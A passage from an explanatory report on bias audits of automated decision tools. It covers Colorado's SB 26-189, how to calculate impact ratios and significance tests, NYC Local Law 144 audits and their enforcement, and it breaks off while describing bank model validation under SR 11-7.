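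The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but in July the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

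The new law does not require an audit at any stage, and its deadlines concern individual decisions. Before a tool materially influences a decision about a job, loan, home or similar opportunity, the deployer must tell the person that it uses such a tool. If the person is turned down, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to request more information, including the tool's version number. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, though the law requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. This addresses over-trust in the tool only for people who ask for a review.

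These rules could still help someone who wants to audit. Developers must notify deployers of any update likely to materially affect the tool's results, including changes to model parameters or default settings. The supermarket would then know when to repeat its tests. However, the notice is due only "within a reasonable time", which may be after the update. Developers must keep version records and change logs for three years. Deployers must also keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance with the law, so an auditor cannot count on finding every applicant's score.

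The explanations may also produce more complaints, because rejected applicants will learn that software played a part. But an applicant who sees only one decision cannot tell whether the tool disadvantages a whole group. The new law also gives applicants no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its requirements. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. With so little staff time, the department is unlikely to examine many tools that nobody has complained about.

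## Calculating a bias result and judging what it shows

An audit's main finding is often a number that compares how two groups fared. The most common one, the impact ratio, is easy to calculate, but an auditor who reports only that ratio can miss a serious bias or mistake a coincidence for bias.

### From counts to a ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket, and the hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the calculation with the same figures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, which is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The men's ratio is therefore 1, and the women's is

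0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule, which pymetrics applied to its models, comes from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The supermarket's tool only just passes, since the ratio would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

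The choice of denominator matters when there are more than two groups. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticises a formula common in fairness software that divides by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate. Suppose a tool advances 45 per cent of white applicants, 60 per cent of Asian applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.89 if their rate is divided by that of white applicants, the majority group, but 0.67 if it is divided by that of Asian applicants, the highest rate.

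Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes if the auditor counts rejections instead of successes. If a tool advances 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.92, well above the usual 0.8 threshold, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. Auditors should therefore publish the counts so that readers can make both comparisons.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

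Even a tool that treats men and women alike will rarely advance exactly equal shares of them, because the people who happen to apply differ from month to month. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise in this way. DCI Consulting (2010), a firm that also audits hiring tools, lists two tests as the most common, the *z* test and Fisher's exact test. The *z* test divides the gap between the selection rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

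*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for everyone together. For the supermarket,

*z* = 0.10 / √[0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.4.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if *z* is above about 2 or below about −2. A value of 1.4 means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16 per cent of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, *z* is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times.

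The ratio is 0.8 in both cases because it measures only the size of the gap. The test measures how unlikely a gap that large would be by chance, which depends heavily on the number of applicants. The ratio and the test can therefore give conflicting results, as in the last two rows of the table.

| Applicants in each group | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
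| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

With ten applicants in each group, the low ratio of 0.60 depends on a single decision. If one of the five places that went to men had gone to a woman, four men and four women would have advanced and the ratio would have been 1. DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* describes a check of this kind, the "flip-flop" standard, which courts have endorsed. For groups this small, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than the *z* test.

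With 10,000 people in each group, the gap is almost certainly real, but it is only two percentage points. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, argues that significance tests have little practical value with very large datasets, where almost any difference is statistically significant. The gap still means that 200 fewer women than men advanced, so the supermarket should ask whether it could easily avoid it.

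As with matched applications, a result that is not significant does not show that the tool is unbiased. If the true selection rates were 50 and 40 per cent, an audit with 100 applicants in each group would find a significant difference only about 30 per cent of the time. It would need nearly 400 in each group to find one 80 per cent of the time.

A confidence interval for the ratio shows the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, which covers anything from a severe disadvantage to a slight advantage for women. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.73 to 0.88. The larger audit shows that women are at a disadvantage, but not whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.8. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) reviews methods for drawing such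 inferences from samples.

### What the four-fifths rule means in law

The EEOC's guidelines already allow for the ratio and the significance test to disagree. A gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", while a larger gap may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

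Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, according to Watkins and colleagues, and neither settles a case alone. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that the job requires it. Raghavan and Kim (2023), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, also stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test of discrimination. An auditor should therefore not call a tool "compliant" because its ratio is 0.85, or conclude from a ratio of 0.75 that the employer broke the law.

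The EEOC may also rescind the guidelines' main provisions. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to do so through a final rule in November, effective January 2027. The US Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*. But rescinding them would not repeal the statute that lets workers sue over disparate impact. New York City's hiring rule has its own definition of the impact ratio, so auditors there would still have to calculate it.

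### Applicants whose sex is unknown

Now suppose that another 30 people applied without stating their sex. The figures above leave them out, although the tool scored them too. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such applicants could change a group's result. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*),

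provided that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. The lower figure assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper figure that all of them did. For women, the limits are 40/130 = 0.31 and 70/130 = 0.54. Dividing both by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.62 and 1.08. At the upper limit, women would be the most selected group and men would have a ratio of 0.93.

These bounds are extreme because they combine two unlikely assumptions, that all 30 are women and that the tool treated all 30 the same way. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first is unlikely in practice. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of men and women as the known ones, 15 of them would be women, and the women's ratio would lie between (40/115) / 0.5 = 0.70 and (55/115) / 0.5 = 0.96.

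The choice of assumption can change the overall result. In the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 70 per cent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28 per cent under the milder one. But the milder assumption may be too generous. Women who expect discrimination, for example, may be less willing to state their sex, and the literature that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed suggested that people with missing data seldom resemble the rest.

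Even the extreme bounds are too narrow, because they hold the men's rate fixed. Suppose the supermarket's records show that 12 of the 30 unknown applicants advanced. If those 12 were men and the 18 rejected were women, the men's rate would rise to 62/112 and the women's would fall to 40/118, for a ratio of 0.61. If the 12 were women and the 18 were men, the ratio would be 1.10.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of people who did not disclose their group. This could help narrow the bounds, but, as the example shows, only if the auditor also knows something about who those people are. A bigger audit does not narrow the bounds if the group of the same share of applicants is unknown. With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and 300 applicants whose group is unknown, the significance test becomes far more decisive, but the range remains 0.62 to 1.08. The supermarket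 would improve the audit more by persuading more applicants to disclose their group.

### How the cut-off changes the result

When a tool gives applicants scores instead of a yes or no, the ratio depends on the cut-off, as in the earlier example where the cut-off moved from 70 to 80.

Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and their means are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The table shows the share of each group that scores above each of four cut-offs.

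| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the higher group's mean | 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.94 |
| Median of both groups together | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| One standard deviation above the higher group's mean | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| Two standard deviations above the higher group's mean | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule at the median and fails it at the higher cut-offs, even though the scores are the same. A small difference in averages becomes a large relative difference among the highest scorers. Employers with many applicants for each job set high cut-offs, so they will see the biggest gaps.

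For tools that produce scores, New York City's rule sets the cut-off at the median score of the full sample. The auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group above that median, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023). The impact ratio is each group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the median score at the supermarket were 55, the audit would compare the shares of men and women above 55, even though recruiters interview only people above 70.

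Few employers use the median score as their cut-off, although it offers a common standard for software whose customers choose different cut-offs. *Local Law 144*, by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at the auditing firm Holistic AI (2023), shows that a comparison at the median can hide almost any gap at higher cut-offs. One of its examples uses two groups with the same average score but different spreads. Suppose men's and women's scores both average 50, with standard deviations of 12 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. But only 0.6 per cent of women score above 70, compared with 4.8 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.13.

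The problem also appears in real data. Filippi and colleagues analysed ten models that a recruitment company had trained, with scores for about 77,000 candidates. The company advanced people who scored at least 50 out of 100. In four of 20 comparisons by sex or ethnicity, the four-fifths rule gave different results at the median score and at the company's cut-off. In three of the four, the ratio passed at the median but failed at the company's cut-off. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off. In the fourth, the ratio for Asian candidates failed at the median, at just under 0.80, but passed at the company's cut-off, at 0.91.

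Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives, the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average can pass even when the ratio is below 0.8 at many cut-offs. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, which would pass, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65 per cent of cut-offs. Filippi and colleagues agree that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it. The supermarket's auditor should report the ratio at 70, and at a few scores on either side in case the supermarket moves the cut-off. Averages over many cut-offs make more sense for a developer that does not know how its customers will use the scores.

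### What the impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio only compares how often groups advance, even when the cut-off is right and the data are complete. The table lists five things it omits and what an auditor would need to measure each.

| Omitted | Measure to add | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Selection rates among applicants with similar qualifications | Job-related qualifications of every applicant |
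| Accuracy | Share of correct predictions in each group | Later job performance, or independent ratings of applicants |
| Error rates | Share of qualified applicants rejected, and of unqualified applicants advanced, in each group | The same, including for rejected applicants |
| Small groups | Exact tests and confidence intervals, with results combined over time or across sites | Raw counts, kept for several years |
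| Later human decisions | Impact ratio at each stage and for the whole process | Records that follow each applicant to a job offer |

**Qualifications.** Suppose the tool advances 60 per cent of applicants with retail experience and 20 per cent of those without, regardless of sex. If 75 of the 100 men have experience, 45 + 5 = 50 men advance. If 50 of the 100 women have experience, 30 + 10 = 40 women advance. The impact ratio is still 0.8, but it is 1 among applicants with the same experience. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls this comparison conditional statistical parity.

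Adjusting for a qualification can hide bias if the qualification itself is unfair. If the tool marked down people with career gaps and the auditor compared only applicants with similar gaps, the result would not show the bias caused by that penalty. The auditor should therefore adjust only for qualifications that the employer can show are relevant to the job.

**Accuracy and error rates.** A tool can also have a perfect impact ratio but still work badly for one group. In the next example, half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and 50 men and 50 women advance.

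| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and advanced | 45 | 25 |
| Qualified but rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Unqualified but advanced | 5 | 25 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 45 | 25 |

The tool is right about 90 per cent of the men but does no better than chance for the women. It advances 90 per cent of qualified men and 50 per cent of qualified women. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines the gap between these two rates as the equal opportunity difference, which here is 50 − 90 = −40 percentage points.

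A developer could produce such a result by adding randomly chosen women until the ratio looked good. Raghavan and Kim warn that using measures of this type as targets encourages developers to game them, and they recommend combining several measures.

However, the measures can conflict. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, a tool that makes no mistakes will advance exactly those people, and the women's impact ratio will be 0.67. Raising it to 0.8 would require advancing some unqualified women or rejecting some qualified men. Auditors and their clients should therefore agree before the audit which measure takes priority, and question whether their definition of "qualified" is biased.

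The practical advantage of the impact ratio is that auditors can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, a paper from the auditing firm Eticas.ai, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) think New York chose the ratio for this reason, though they call it "limited and misleading" as the only test of fairness. Calculating error rates requires reliable information about every applicant, which the supermarket lacks for the people it rejected. If the only evidence of who was qualified is past ratings by biased managers, the error rates will be misleading too.

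**Small groups.** New York's rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In an audit of 200 people, such a group has at most three members, and one decision could move its ratio by a third or more. Including the group can also distort the other groups' ratios. If all three members advance, their selection rate of 100 per cent becomes the denominator, and the ratio for men, who advance at a rate of 50 per cent, falls from 1 to 0.5.

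But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, the rule would allow the auditor to leave out a group of 900, which is more than enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the exclusion because it can remove Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, among others, from the results. A better rule would require auditors to report the counts for every group, with a confidence interval to show how uncertain a small group's ratio is. For the smallest groups, matched applications may be the only way to get enough data within a year.

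**Later human decisions.** An impact ratio for the tool measures only the tool's output. Suppose the tool advances women at 90 per cent of the men's rate, and recruiters then make offers to the remaining women at 85 per cent of the rate for the remaining men. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which fails it.

The EEOC's guidelines start with the result of the whole hiring process, the "bottom line". If that result shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually do not examine the individual stages. This approach would catch the supermarket's problem, but it could miss a biased tool whose effects recruiters happen to offset. An auditor with linked records can calculate both the overall result and the result for each stage. If the supermarket provides only the tool's scores, the audit report should state that it covers who advanced,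 not who got a job.

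## Hiring: what mandatory bias audits have produced

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. The City Council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Since then, researchers have searched for the published audits, analysed their contents and interviewed auditors, and the state has examined how well the city enforces the law. None of this work measured who got hired, so it is better evidence about the audits than about their effect on applicants.

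### Which tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool gives each candidate a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A computer must also have helped to choose the inputs and how much each one counts. Finally, the employer must use the output in one of three ways:

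1. it relies on the output alone;
2. it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
3. it uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

If the supermarket in the running example had stores in New York and interviewed everyone who scored above 70, the law would cover its tool. The law would also cover the tool if the score counted for 40 per cent of the decision, and experience and a manager's impression for 30 per cent each, but not if all three counted equally.

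Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different legal duties, and an outsider can't tell which of them the law covers. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts involved with the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. They also point out that the law doesn't cover scoring formulas whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose the weights to discriminate.

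The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but not software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, according to the city's guidance for employers, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A tool that never shows a job to older women or Black engineers therefore needs no audit. The law also covers only jobs linked to an office in the city.

The law makes the employer or employment agency responsible for the audit. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool but does not have to. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are based in New York. But the vendor usually holds the data and the model that an auditor needs. Auditors told the researchers that they had serious difficulty getting data from either employers or vendors.

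### What an employer has to do

The table sets out the main duties. The fines come from the text that the New York City Council passed.

| | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An independent auditor's calculation of impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool | Any pass mark; other traits, such as age and disability |
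| Publication | A summary on the employer's careers page before use, kept there for six months after the last use | Any central register of audits |
| Notice | At least 10 business days' warning to candidates who live in the city, naming what the tool assesses | Any duty to offer another way to apply |
| Fines | Up to $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use a separate violation | Whether fines also multiply by applicant or job posting |

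The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation if one is available, but under the rule employers need not provide an alternative. Other laws may still require one, for example for a disabled applicant. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is among the accounts that overstate the law by describing a right to opt out of the tool.

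The law's most important omission is a pass mark. DCWP tells employers that the law does not require them to act on a poor result. In one worked example in the DCWP rule, an imaginary employer scores 168 applicants of known sex for "culture fit". Four of the seven racial and ethnic groups have impact ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city discrimination laws would still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

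The law instead relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer tools and vendors a reason to build them. For that to work, employers have to publish the audits, applicants have to find and understand them, and the figures have to describe the tool as the employer uses it.

### An audit before use, based on earlier use

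Local Law 144 requires a tool to be audited before an employer uses it, but the auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool has already assessed. If an employer is about to adopt the tool, those records come from other employers that have already used it.

An employer that already uses the tool may also rely on pooled data, as long as it gives the auditor its own records. DCWP does not require the employers in a pool to be hiring for the same kind of job. Pooling can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose the supermarket contributes 1,000 of a pool's 50,000 applicants, and women make up half of its applicants and half of the rest. With its high cut-off, 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women advance, a ratio of 0.6. At the other employers, 50 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women advance. The ratio for the whole pool is 0.95, and the supermarket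 can post that figure on its website.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". That phrase has no settled meaning, because statistical significance describes a difference between groups, not an amount of data. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lets the auditor decide whether there is enough historical data, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. Auditors may not fill gaps in the data by inferring an applicant's race or sex from a name.

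In one of the rule's examples, an employment agency starts using a tool four months after an audit based on test data. When that audit expires, the agency still has too few records of its own and may rely on test data again. It could therefore use the tool on real applicants for 20 months before anyone had to examine a real decision.

### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' bias audits in late 2023 as a job seeker might. They covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

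| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. Where no audit could be found, the employer may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where nobody would look. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

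The sample overrepresents professional jobs, so a study of warehouses or restaurants might give different results. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers sent by email. Neither problem affects what they learned about using the system. Many gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. Some found what looked like a notice but was a statement that the employer did not use such tools, and one employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its software. The follow-up survey turned up two audits that the search had missed. Few applicants will find these documents if trained students with a list of employers could not.

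Applicants who do find an audit may not learn much from it. None of the 13 different reports in the study explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants would also need to know how biased human recruiters are by comparison, but no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them.

### Why the published results look good

The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues think employers with poor results probably kept them private, though hiring software in New York could also be mostly fair. Their evidence includes one employer that took down its audit before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool.

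Auditors gave a similar account in interviews for *Auditing Work*. Wright and colleagues report that people in the industry said many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said they had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These accounts fit the incentives, but they are recollections from people who sell audits and would gain from stricter rules, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part.

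Those incentives discourage employers from publishing audits. If the city counts one violation a day, an employer that uses an unaudited tool for a year could be fined at most about $547,500. That is a large sum for a small business, but if the employer thinks it has only a 1 per cent chance of paying the fine, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators a figure to use against the employer, and the law offers no protection for publishing it. A lawyer could reasonably advise the employer not to publish, even though that would break the law.

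An employer also controls which data goes into the audit. DCWP lets it limit the historical data to a region or a period if the summary explains why. An employer could privately run the calculation on several periods and give the auditor data from the one with the best results. None of the studies shows how often that happens, and a published table would not reveal it.

### What 116 audits contained

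Gerchick and colleagues, led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, compiled the fullest collection of audits. They spent hundreds of hours searching from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors, and 11 auditing firms. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. The researchers probably missed some, because the city keeps no register and several employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

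Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the ratios in such an audit will be close to 1 if the groups are large, whether or not the real tool is biased. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

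The reports with historical data had a different weakness. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue's tools from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington appeared to share results from the same analyses. The law allows this, but shared results may not show how JetBlue treats its own applicants, because its cut-off score may differ from Pfizer's.

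Much of the other information was missing too.

| Missing information | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Job for which the employer used the tool | 62% |
| Name of the auditor | 3.4% |

The law requires disclosure of the first of these and of the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, but not of the job or the auditor's name. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. With that much data missing, an apparent pass could be a fail, as the earlier calculation of bounds showed.

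Even the reported figures were less favourable than the Cornell study suggests, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The two findings are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent nine-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. An employer can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 even though about half of all audits show a possible problem.

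All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. These comparisons involve smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone, so chance will have produced some of the low ratios. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but the law does not require a significance test or a confidence interval.

Auditors did not always follow the formula either. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This happened mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the group with the highest rate was very small. There are good arguments for excluding such a group, but when auditors make different choices, their ratios are not comparable.

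Some companies drew stronger conclusions than these figures justified. One tool's dashboard marked every result green, although the audit used only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm reported a failure of any kind.

### How the city enforced the law

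DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. In testimony to the City Council, it described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who received no notice will rarely know that a tool was involved.

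In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's auditors phoned 311, the city's helpline, with questions about hiring tools. Staff misdirected 75 per cent of these test calls, so they never reached DCWP. The low number of complaints was therefore partly due to misdirected calls.

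The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same 32. Back-checks in Gujarat similarly exposed how unreliable the first measurements had been. DLA Piper adds that the department's reviewers had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available. The Comptroller presumed that the same weaknesses affected reviews of other companies.

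The 17 problems concern compliance with Local Law 144, not whether the tools discriminated. An audit could comply fully with the law and still show that a tool is very biased. The state's auditors also did not establish how many employers had failed to publish a required audit, which is probably the larger gap. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

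DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help inspectors decide whether the law covers a tool, because an inspector who sees recruiters at work can judge how heavily they rely on its score. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. The firm sells these audits, so it stands to gain if employers take that advice.

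In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. If the department can demand records from employers that have published nothing, it could begin to distinguish those that are exempt from those that are hiding an audit.

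### Changes to the law that researchers propose

Better enforcement would make more employers publish audits, but it would not make the audits more informative or require anyone to fix a tool. Wright and colleagues would first broaden the law to cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result. The supermarket could then no longer avoid the law by counting the score as one of three equal criteria. Employers would lose an incentive to rely less on their tools, but outsiders could tell who was breaking the law.

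Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. With a public register, job seekers would not have to search for audits, and employers could not replace old results. They also recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and explain how they combined data from different employers. Each report would name the people responsible for decisions about bias, including any updates made in response to the findings.

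The hardest question is whether to add a pass mark. A required minimum ratio would attach consequences to poor results, but it would also give employers more reason to hide them or to select data that pushes the ratio just above the minimum. Wright and colleagues accept that any such minimum would be arbitrary and blunt. They also raise the possibility of a "safe harbour", which would protect employers that publish their results from some legal liability. That would encourage honest reporting but would hurt applicants who might have used the figures in court. A fair compromise might protect an employer only while it investigates and repairs the tool.

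Since 1 January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there cannot answer a discrimination claim merely by showing that it published a table of audit results. But an applicant still needs evidence, which a good audit could supply.

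### Whether hiring became fairer

Comparing audits from successive years comes closest to measuring change. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The other employers may have ignored the yearly deadline, stopped using the tool or posted a new audit that the researchers did not find. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, so they could not show any change. Others mixed old and new data. Most gave no version number, so a higher ratio might reflect a repaired tool, a different tool or a different set of applicants.

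Even a clean comparison would have covered only employers willing to publish audit results two years in a row. It would have measured only the tool's output, not whether more Black or Asian applicants received job offers.

Some evidence suggests that the law changed what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it complied by choosing not to use automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law may do the most good by making employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. But as with Amazon's abandoned algorithm, whether applicants benefit depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the tool. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the public record whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

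Researchers could use records that large employers already hold to study whether New York City's bias audit law changed hiring outcomes. A retailer with stores in the city and in nearby New Jersey could compare job offers by race and sex in both places, before and after July 2023. If the gap between groups narrowed in the city but not in New Jersey, and the retailer had used the same software in both places beforehand, the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need data from many such employers, including those that never published an audit.

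New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. If the study covers only employees, it will leave out applicants the tools rejected.

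## Credit: model validation, fair-lending tests and outside monitors

US banks were checking their models long before New York City required audits of hiring tools. Model validators check whether a bank can rely on a model's predictions, and fair-lending testers check whether the model disadvantages a legally protected group, so a model can pass one check and fail the other.

### How a bank validates a model

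In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed.

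Suppose a bank has built a model that predicts whether applicants for a personal loan will repay. Under the guidance, which the OCC (2011) also published, the bank should take five steps:

1. Before the bank uses the model, validators who did not build it and have no stake in the result examine its design and data. They also vary the inputs to see whether small changes cause large swings in the predictions.
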